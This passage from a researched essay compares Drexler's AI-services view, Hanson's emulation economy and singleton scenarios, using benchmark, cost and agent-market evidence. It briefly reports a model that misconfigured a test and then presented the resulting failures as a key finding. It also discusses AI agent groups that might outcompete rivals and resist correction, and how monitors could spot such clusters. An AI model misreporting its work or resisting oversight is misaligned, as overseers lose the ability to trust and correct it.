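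Drexler grants that competition would push people to hand over control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or financial trading. He argues that strategy is different, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose among. American nuclear strategy took decades of deliberation and still allows a very fast response. Peter McCluskey, also quoted by Hanson, worried that if people had to check every subtask in a programme to cure cancer, the cure might come hours or months later than an independent agent could deliver it. He could not think of a realistic case in which such a delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but he found this one uncomfortably close.

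Drexler's distinction works well for presidents and chief executives, who have the time and the wish to keep their authority. It is less reassuring about ordinary commerce, where many small decisions could become contests of speed. Drexler himself says that agents built simply to make as much money as possible are a particularly difficult problem.

### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

Hanson reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Bergal (2019), which reports an interview with Hanson, describes "lumpiness" as the extent to which AI advances through a few big improvements rather than many small ones. Hanson thinks innovation is rarely lumpy enough for one small project to overtake the world. Drexler's argument instead concerns the lumpiness of tasks, meaning whether they separate into services or are done much better by one large system. Innovation can be lumpy whether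 or not tasks are, which gives four combinations.

| | Innovation comes in many small pieces | Innovation comes in a few large pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks separate easily | Many suppliers sell bounded services | One supplier is far ahead in many bounded services |
| Tasks work best together | Several general AIs compete | One general AI is far ahead |

Drexler's argument supports the top row, and Hanson's supports the left column. Both must be right for there to be a world of many suppliers and bounded services. If Drexler is right but Hanson is wrong, one company could still dominate through its services without building an all-purpose agent.

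Hanson compares the fear of one giant AI with the Marxist prediction that capitalism would end in a few enormous firms. Most scholars now doubt that unregulated firms would grow so large, partly because of the make-or-buy decision. A company tends to make things itself when they must fit closely with its main decisions or when a contract with an outsider would be hard to write, and it buys the rest. Hanson thinks the same pressures will shape AI, and that systems with wider abilities will need more internal structure than today's.

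Firms can also be large for reasons unrelated to tasks, and Hanson lists shared patents, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, and taxes on sales between firms but not on transfers within them. So a concentrated AI industry would be weak evidence that tasks work best together. A single impressive advance is also weak evidence about innovation. Hanson has compared it to one large earthquake, which should hardly change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen, although two in a row would count for more.

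### Markets of AI agents

In the newer form of the services view, the services are AI agents that can hire one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies such economies by whether people designed them or they arose on their own, and by how freely money and disturbances pass between them and the human economy. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, expects an unplanned and open agent economy unless people intervene, which in practice would mean AI agents taking part in the economy we already have.

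Payment would produce specialisation. Suppose an agent answers a customer's request with help from a second agent, which relies on a third. If the market can trace each agent's contribution, it can pass part of the payment down the chain. Agents then earn most by concentrating on what they do comparatively well, and a division of labour appears without a central planner. Agents could also trade priorities. If two personal assistants want the same holiday flat, one could give it up in return for a payment, then spend the money on something its user cares about more.

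*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea further by suggesting that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents that together can do what people can do, although no single agent can. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might coordinate the work while a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in the economy rather than a single machine. It might arrive gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better system for dividing the work among agents.

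They give two reasons to expect this. The first, that individual systems have uneven skills, is weaker now than when they wrote. Most models then could not complete software tasks that took people three hours, but by late 2026 the best agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The second reason is that even when one powerful model can do everything, using it for simple work may be wasteful, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough.

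The cost argument depends on how cheaply agents can trade with each other. Suppose, with invented prices, that a general model can write the financial report for $1.00, while four specialists charge 15 cents each. The specialists are cheaper in total if each of the four handovers, including finding the agent, checking its work and paying it, costs less than 10 cents. If all the models' prices fall by half, the general model charges 50 cents and the specialists charge a total of 30 cents, so each handover must cost less than 5 cents. Cheaper AI does not automatically bring more trade, because the cost of trading has to fall too. This is why Tomašev and colleagues stress common standards that let agents find and use one another's skills.

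AI may also make it cheaper to keep work inside one organisation. Digital agents can exchange information very quickly, a coordinating agent can deal with every other agent directly, and all of them may be copies of one model. Human firms have none of these advantages, so Hanson's comparison with ordinary companies could underestimate how large an AI-run firm would become.

AI agents can evidently start trading without being told to. In experiments reported in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources, needed energy to keep running and could improve their prospects by producing things. Without economic instructions, they exchanged resources, gave one another temporary support and negotiated access to opportunities. But the experimenters chose to make resources scarce and the agents separate, and a company that owns all its agents could tell them to share instead.

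### Could the market become an agent?

Drexler calls the usual argument that closely cooperating services would behave as one agent extraordinarily weak. Game theory offers no standard way to combine separate agents' goals into one, and their interests can conflict. A customer can ask one service to criticise another's proposal. Some services are fixed programs that cannot negotiate or adapt, so they cannot collude. Drexler accepts, however, that connected services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and calls for more study of how to avoid it.

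The newer theory gives this possibility much more weight. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can act as single entities with aims different from their members'. They worry that one group could gather enough computing power to outcompete the rest of the market and resist correction. A services economy would then have produced a candidate singleton. They propose watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information, which they call "intelligence cores", and for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. Detecting either sign would require detailed records of how agents interact, which would be hard to collect across an open economy.

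### What we should see beforehand, and who would disagree

The services view predicts many suppliers, bounded tasks, routing among models (automatic selection of a model for each job) and trade across company boundaries. All of these need careful counting. Ten companies that resell the same model are not ten independent suppliers. A narrow product may be built on general technology, so the generality of AI systems has to be measured separately. Routing among one company's own models divides labour but involves no trade between companies.

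Trade between companies is the most informative of the four because it shows that buyers prefer an outside service to making their own. The number of payments matters less than what alternatives the buyers had, and payments between agents with the same owner should not count.

A singleton theorist could accept all of this, since a lively market could exist both before a singleton and under one. Drexler also concedes that if progress accelerates through privately owned tools, wide gaps could open between competitors and the leader's advantage could become decisive. The 2019 report therefore does not predict that a singleton won't happen. Drexler's clearest disagreement with Bostrom there is about how AI will improve, which he expects to happen through a whole system of research rather than inside one agent.

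One remaining disagreement is over whether very capable services will come before very capable independent agents. If they do, as Drexler expects, people could use them to prepare defences, and an agent that would dominate today's world might be unable to dominate that one. Bostrom's route is more dangerous if the first superintelligence appears in a world with nothing comparable. We should therefore watch whether strong defensive tools spread widely before developers build much stronger agents. In 2023 Drexler admitted that general agents are easier to build than he had thought, which makes the services-first order less certain.

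Combining Drexler's argument with Hanson's gives a sharper test. If tasks separate easily and useful innovations come from many places, even the leading lab should keep buying research tools, data and specialised models from outsiders as progress accelerates. A lab on the way to a decisive lead should increasingly make these itself and stop selling its best versions. Suppose the probability of continued buying is 0.6 if the services view is right and 0.2 if a singleton is coming. Observing it would then favour the services view by three to one. Routing among models might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so observing it would favour the services view by only about 1.1 to one. These numbers are guesses, and the test works only for purchases that the lab could replace with its own work. Chips and electricity don't count, because even a lab close to dominance would probably still have to buy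 them.

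## The case for an emulation economy and what it predicts

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) explores the possibility that computers could one day run copies of human minds. Billions of these minds already exist, whereas engineers would have to design Drexler's AI services or an AI that might win Bostrom's race.

Hanson compares the idea to moving an old program to a new computer. Programmers can study the program, guess how it works and write a new version. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, so that the old program runs without anyone having to understand it. Doing this for a brain would take three technologies, according to a talk with the same title as the book, Hanson's *The Age of Em*:

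- cheap, fast computers that do many calculations in parallel
- scans of a particular brain, detailed enough to show which types of cell it has and how they connect
- models of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out

None of these is good enough yet, but Hanson thinks all three plausibly could be within about a century.

Researchers would need to know what each type of cell does with its signals, but they would not need a theory of how billions of cells together produce intelligence. The drawback is that an em's owner could only copy it, erase it, pause it or change its speed, and could not combine one em's musical skill with another's memories. Hanson adopts this limit as a simplifying assumption.

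### From copies to low wages and fast growth

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, mostly because machines get better. Factories can turn out more machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra people. A textbook formula for output shows why:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is machines and other capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Doubling the capital alone raises output by 26%, while doubling capital and labour together doubles it. If factories could make substitutes for workers as fast as they make machines, the economy could grow as fast as the factories could multiply. Hanson thinks it could plausibly double every month.

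Wages would meanwhile fall. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how. If an em engineer earns $50 an hour and the hardware to run it rents for $5 (both figures are invented), each new copy brings in a profit of $45 an hour, so owners start many copies. The extra engineers push the wage down, and their demand for hardware pushes the rent up, until the two are equal. An em then earns just enough to keep running. Humans competing for the same work would have to accept that wage, which would probably be too low for them to live on.

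In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson predicts that all humans would quickly have to retire. Together they would be rich, because they would start out owning all the capital, but people who owned little besides their ability to work would need insurance or charity. Most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans, and many copies would last only a few hours. Hanson's talk describes an em plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour working days. Every day the plumber splits into a thousand copies, each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. The em era might last only a year or two, and Hanson does not try to predict what would follow.

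Hanson also infers monthly doubling from past growth. By his figures, the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and now doubles every 15 years. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250 times, and industry about 67 times. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and we can't infer from them what would cause a third. A reviewer for the economics site Econlib (2016), who accepted brain emulation for the sake of argument, still wrote that the book's reasoning "isn't very rigorous".

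### Would emulations come first?

The scenario requires ems to arrive before engineers build AI that can do the same work. In his talk, Hanson roughly estimates how long building that AI would take. He asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability they had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries, compared with a century for ems.

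That estimate looks much less plausible now that AI agents can do many day-long software tasks. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists about a "moderate" level of progress, at which AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that AI would reach at least this level by 2030. Brain emulation would need an extraordinary speed-up of its own to come first.

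Hanson's other argument does not depend on a timetable. In a blog post about a bet, Hanson reasoned that building a complex system from scratch takes enormous effort, so it makes little sense to redesign bacteria, cities, languages or legal codes when existing ones already contain the necessary detail. The human mind is one of the most intricate systems known, and the economy has adapted to its details. Emulations would inherit all this at once and should therefore have a strong competitive advantage.

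Hanson (2026) returned to the scenario in *The Age of EM*, a talk at a meeting organised by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes future technologies. In the earlier talk, he called emulation plausible enough to be worth considering, but not certain. Most of his predictions assume that ems are the first cheap human-level AI. Fast progress in engineered AI makes that less likely, but it does not show that his economics is wrong.

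### Two bets on which minds will do the work

Hanson has bet on his view against Joshua Fox at even odds. Each stakes whatever $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 is worth when the bet ends. The bet ends when artificial minds of at least human level first control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computing power. Hanson wins if ems, or AI closely based on them, control most of the artificial minds' share. In doubtful cases, the two will judge whether the leading AI is closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to general algorithms like those in AI journals.

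Hanson's bet with the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett is about whether em-like automation or other AI automation will contribute more to output. It applies once US labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls below 10%. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts. In October 2024 its 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3% chance. Their forecast concerns only which technology leads after most people have stopped working, so it is not a prediction that people will keep their jobs.

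Hanson could win his bet with Fox and lose his bet with Barnett, because a detailed model of a brain might need far more computing power than an engineered AI that does the same work. If it needed 1,000 times as much, ems that produced 1% of the output would use about 91% of the computing power.

Participation is also a slow measure of automation, because workers who lose their jobs still count as participants while they look for new ones. It can fall without any automation too, for example as the population ages.

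### What growth, wages and jobs can reveal

Any machine that can do a worker's job and is cheap to copy adds to labour in the formula for output just as an em does, and the argument about wages applies to it equally. Fast growth, falling wages and copied workers would therefore be signs that machines can replace people, but would be of little help in telling whether those machines were ems.

The survey by Karger and colleagues, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, helps show how informative such signs could be. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public forecast the US economy, first on their own expectations about AI and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive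 and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios covered what AI could do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how far regulation and habit would delay its use.

The economists' own median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year. If the rapid scenario occurred, they expected 3.5% by 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. Output doubles every 20 years at 3.5% and about every ten at 7%, whereas Hanson's monthly doubling would multiply it about 4,000-fold in a year. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. The bottom of their 80% range for participation was 45.5%, still far above the 10% in Barnett's bet.

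A world of ems could fit the rapid scenario as well as a world of AI agents could, so none of these figures would tell them apart. Ordinary growth wouldn't show that machines still lacked human abilities, either. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Economists who expected little change pointed to slow adoption and the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, obstacles that would also hold back ems.

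Extremely fast growth would be more informative, but mainly about whether machines do most of the work. In the following example, which uses invented probabilities, an observer thinks people and machines are equally likely to do most of the work. If machines do, the observer follows Metaculus in giving a 3% chance that those machines are ems. The observer then sees US output per person rise by at least 15% in one year.

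| Who does most of the work | Starting estimate | Probability of a 15% rise | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ems | 1.5% | 0.6 | 3.5% |
| Other AI | 48.5% | 0.5 | 94.5% |
| People | 50% | 0.01 | 2% |

The rise almost rules out an economy that still runs on human work, but it only increases the emulation economy's share of the two machine futures' combined probability from 3% to 3.6%.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet on a rise of this size. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person has grown by at least 15% within a year, after inflation. They would break even on average if the chance of winning were 20%. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count.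 They don't specify what kind of AI must cause the growth.

Hanson has proposed a market that could give an earlier warning. In his Overcoming Bias post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he suggests splitting an investment fund into two assets. The first becomes the fund if participation drops from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date, and the second becomes the fund if it doesn't. If the fund costs $100 and the first asset costs $2, the implied chance of sudden mass job loss is roughly 2%. (The true chance might be lower, since workers may pay extra for protection.) This price would not distinguish ems from other AI either, but a market could do so by splitting the first asset again according to which technology had taken the jobs.

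The pattern of job losses might separate the futures better than the number of jobs lost. Hanson told MIT IDE that ems would be very close substitutes for people, so if they were better at any jobs, they would probably be better at most. Machines very unlike people are more likely to leave people many jobs. An em economy should therefore displace workers in most occupations at about the same time, while other AI should do so unevenly. As of 5 December 2026, the median forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) are that by 2035 the United States will have 10% fewer software developers than in 2025 but 12% more registered nurses, and that median hourly wages will rise by 3%.

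If jobs do change in this way, that will be only weak evidence against ems, because ems without good robot bodies would also replace programmers before nurses. It can also be hard to establish that AI caused the change. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but the fall was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI.

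If most ems are going to be copies of a few hundred people, companies should compete to scan the most productive workers. This would be an economic sign specific to ems, because a company that uses AI agents has no reason to do that. The sign might appear late, though. Hanson thinks the em revolution won't come soon but could take only five years once it begins, and he advises people to prepare instead of waiting for clear signs.

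### Are language models em-like?

They do not meet the definition of an emulation, because nobody builds them from a particular brain. They are also clearly closer to the AI-journal end of the spectrum in Hanson's bet with Fox.

Language models may still resemble people in more than writing style. In his introduction to the Mindscape episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), the physicist Sean Carroll, who hosts the podcast, said there was now evidence that language models had rediscovered human modes of thinking. That would make them more human-like but wouldn't make them copies of people, just as two students can solve a problem by the same method without either copying the other.

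Language models complicate Hanson's argument about inheritance because they take in an enormous amount of human knowledge and habit without anyone having to reinvent it. Hanson may be right that minds which inherit from people will beat minds built from nothing, and still lose both bets because text was an easier way to inherit than brain scans. Scans might keep some advantage, since people know how to do many things that they cannot put into words.

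This is why the wording of the bet with Barnett matters. If "em-like" included language models, Hanson could win even if nobody had ever emulated a brain. To be a useful signal, the term has to refer to how a mind was made rather than how human it seems.

### Copies that act together

Shulman argues that even an economy of billions of competing ems could lead to a singleton. An owner could save an em when it is rested and focused, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for quick tasks, but the copies would have to accept deletion. Some people might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, or might care more about a shared cause than about their own survival. With wages close to the cost of hardware, ems who accepted deletion could outbid the rest. The result would be what Shulman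 calls superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

The same method could produce loyalty. A government could test one em exhaustively, save it, and keep replacing its working copies with the saved version before their views drifted. Billions of copies could then staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. Rival superorganisms could also enforce treaties with joint inspection teams of copies from each side. Regular resets would stop the inspectors from using what they learned against the country they inspected. If enough powers joined these treaties, they would form a singleton by agreement. Shulman thinks they would have a strong motive to join, because unrestrained competition would push all of them into risky changes to their ems' minds.

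Hanson disagreed in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, replying that successful small groups, such as firms, tend to share values much more closely than large ones, such as nations. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned, and a single version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thought ordinary contracts could secure most of the gains. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He concluded that em organisations would be at most somewhat larger than today's.

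This is a good answer to the idea that superorganisms would keep growing until one covered the world. It is a weaker answer to the inspection scheme, which requires inspectors each side can trust but not shared values.

In a 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied his argument to any intelligent software that is cheap to copy, not only ems. Hanson's point about merging is weaker for engineered AI, because developers can pool what its copies learn, as with Drexler's self-driving cars. Tightly coordinated copies would therefore be poor evidence for an emulation economy, and they might lead to a singleton more easily if they were not ems. Copies that worked for rival owners and still pursued shared aims would be the most worrying case, because ordinary contracts would not explain their shared aims.

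## Are AI systems becoming more general or more specialised?

AI systems are becoming more general in at least one sense, because the leading models can do more kinds of task than their predecessors. But "general" can also mean that a system keeps pursuing goals from one task to the next, or that customers buy a single system for everything. These properties don't always go together. A chatbot can answer questions about law, chemistry and cooking, but it stops after each answer. A heating controller may run for years but do only one thing. A company can buy a dozen specialised products that run on the same broad model.

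Drexler accepted in 2023 that broad models make specialised services easier to build. We should therefore expect such models under both the singleton view and the services view, and their existence is little evidence for one over the other. However, an assistant with standing authority over someone's money, email and work is harder to describe as a bounded service.

### A common factor in test scores

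*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. People who do well on vocabulary tests, for example, also tend to do well on puzzles. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly different benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation is 1 if the models come in the same order on two benchmarks, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that ranks high in maths therefore usually ranks high in coding too.

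Principal component analysis shows how much of the variation a single factor can explain. It combines a model's scores into a weighted sum:

G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the model's scores on n benchmarks, and w₁ to wₙ are weights whose squares add up to 1. The method picks the weights that make G vary as much as possible between models. The share of the variation that G explains is its variance divided by the sum of the benchmarks' variances. With 15 equally variable but uncorrelated benchmarks, G could explain only a fifteenth, or about 7%. If every pair had the same correlation r, the share would be (1 + 14r)/15, which is 75% when r is 0.73.

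Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a different selection of models and benchmarks and found that the first component explained about half of the variation in scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The largest was 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and even the hardest tier of FrontierMath had a weight of 0.19. A second, smaller component was borderline statistically significant, and the rest looked like noise.

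The factor may look stronger than it is. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the most similar models, which could inflate the correlations between scores. Progress over time also raises the correlations. One benchmark in the ranking data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The correlations may be much lower among models released within a few months of one another.

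### Does one ability improve everything?

The second component was named "Claudiness" because it turned out to track one company's products. Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and 2025 did relatively well at tasks that involve operating a computer, and relatively badly at understanding video and at advanced maths. OpenAI's GPT-5 was at the opposite end of the scale.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models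 exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, although that training might also improve performance elsewhere.

The reason scores rise together matters more for telling the futures apart than the size of the common factor does. In a deep world, one discovery could put a project ahead in every field at once, the kind of large, sudden advance that Hanson doubts. In a contingent world, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and a specialist with rare data could stay ahead in its own field. This would fit Drexler's picture better but wouldn't rule out concentration, because the richest developer could afford to work on nearly everything.

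A new test of an unusual skill could help settle the matter. If a model's overall score predicted its result on this test as accurately as it predicts results on familiar ones, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what data developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual.

More recent results show similar differences between companies. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale by fitting a curve for each benchmark, as Epoch AI explains. A standard form of such a curve is

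expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply the score rises. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall in 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra reached a record 170 on maths alone, but on software engineering it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167.

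*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) found a similar weakness in Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, using a different set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The model came first overall but did badly at software engineering. These systems are very broad and only mildly specialised. They have recognisable strengths, but the gaps on Epoch's index are only a few points, compared with 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

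### General models in specialist work

Protein design is a harder test of breadth, because specialised programs already do it well. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a model it had trained specifically on proteins. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, its general models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code.

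凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives details of the laboratory tests. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into those shapes, and selected which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

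OpenAI's models had higher success rates when they redesigned existing molecules, which is probably easier because the starting molecule already works. They wrote 182 new sequences for the target-binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 128 of these bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 179 still bound. On MotifBench, a computer test in which a protein has to contain a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

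General models are clearly taking on work that specialised models used to do. But a general model and several specialised ones produced the 10.9% figure together, so we can't infer from it that the specialised ones have become unnecessary. To find out, OpenAI would need to repeat the experiment with the general model also writing the sequences and choosing the candidates. As it stands, the case fits Drexler's expectation that general systems will direct more specialised ones.

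Ordinary office work also reveals weaknesses that benchmark scores can miss. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the output against a list of requirements they would set for an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set an output limit that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

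*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round with newer models, none of the six tested met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Even the highest score for "general capability" therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a particular employer's work to the usual standard.

These tests probably understate how much office work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the organisers drop each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look incapable of replacing anyone. The number of tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would be a better indicator of breadth than the average score on the tasks it has kept.

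The business school professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, but calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps leave room for specialised services, but perhaps only for as long as they last.

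### Why use a large model for small jobs?

Cost is a more durable reason to specialise. Belcak and colleagues argued in 2025 that small language models should do most of the work inside AI agents. An agent mostly repeats a few narrow operations, such as extracting a date or filling in a form, and a small model can be good enough at these, easier to adapt and much cheaper. The agent would use a large model only for work that needed broad knowledge or open conversation.

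A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose, with invented prices, that a large model costs $1.00 per task, a small one costs 10 cents, and checking the small model's answer costs 5 cents. If the answer fails the check, the large model does the task from the beginning. When the small model succeeds in a share s of cases, the average cost in dollars is

0.10 + 0.05 + (1 − s) × 1.00

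Trying the small model first saves money whenever it succeeds more than 15% of the time. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the average cost is 35 cents. This assumes that the check catches every mistake, which may be realistic for code with good tests but not for a business plan, where finding the flaw can take as much skill as writing the plan.

OpenAI now does something similar in its personal agents, called dots. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that in November the company began routing some of the agents' tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. 方 (2026) reports in *OpenAI力推AI助理Dots 高運算成本與用戶隱私成發展瓶頸* that one of these models, GPT-6.1 Terra, does better than Astra on some tasks at a tenth of the cost. Another, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra on OpenAI's own test of more demanding everyday jobs, such as booking classes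 and ordering groceries.

Terra, however, is a generalist. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list visual reasoning, computer use and writing among its uses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as a versatile model for everyday work and Astra as the model for the hardest projects. The choice is between a more expensive generalist and a cheaper one. Such routing shows that a single model isn't the best choice for every task, but it is weak evidence for a world of narrow services. It is even weaker evidence for a world of many suppliers, because OpenAI makes all three models.

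Customers also mix models themselves. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, describes a personal agent that ran entirely on Anthropic's models, with one of the largest directing the work and smaller ones carrying it out. He went back to paying for OpenAI's coding product as well, because Astra was so good at using a computer. This is only one enthusiast's experience, but it shows that a customer with access to a very general system may still want a second one.

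The pressure to spend less on AI is more widespread. Kan and colleagues note that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, and 方 reports that Apple, Goldman Sachs and other large companies have begun to limit what their employees spend on AI.

### One subscription or many products?

In September and October 2026, OpenAI added slide-making, credit scores, health summaries, flashcards and virtual clothes fitting to ChatGPT. Customers could once have used a separate app for each. On this evidence, customers are moving towards buying one general product.

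In an opposite example from the same release notes, OpenAI has started to let some subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance inside other companies' apps. These subscribers may use several specialised products that all run on OpenAI's models. The share of a customer's AI work that goes to their most-used model, whatever the product's brand, would be a better measure than the number of products, but calculating it would require usage records from customers or suppliers.

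Some specialised models also exist for reasons other than performance. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, only to users it has approved, and subscribers to one security service can use its Daybreak Blue models only inside that service. Misuse could be dangerous in both biology and computer security, so a developer may keep a model separate to control who can use it. If so, more specialised products could appear even while the underlying technology becomes more general.

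### Agents that keep going

AI systems have quickly become able to run for longer, but the evidence is a mixture of reviews, company statements and tests. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that in 2025, automated tasks in OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes. In July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and said it could work on a project for hours. Around the same time, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described MirrorCode, a test in which AI systems rebuild existing programs from scratch and can work on their own for weeks. The best score by early July was 56%.

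At the end of September, OpenAI introduced dots, which it describes as always-on agents that continue to work between conversations. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects it to apps and decides what it may do on its own. The dot can also text the user without being asked. Dots compete with Meta's Muse and a product from the startup Instinct. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot, another personal agent, has 800,000 paid weekly users.

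| System | How long it can work | Who sets the work | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas browser agent, 2025 | A few minutes | The user, one task at a time | Journalists' experience |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Hours | The user, one project at a time | Company statement |
| Models in MirrorCode, mid-2026 | Weeks | Researchers, one program at a time | Scored test |
| Dots, since September 2026 | No fixed end | The user's goals, plus tasks the dot proposes | Company description |

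The rows measure different things, so the apparently smooth rise in the second column can be misleading. Watching for a suitable flat can last for months but involve hardly any independent decisions. Rebuilding a large program requires many decisions but gives the system no authority outside its task. Success at either task wouldn't show how well an agent could run a department.

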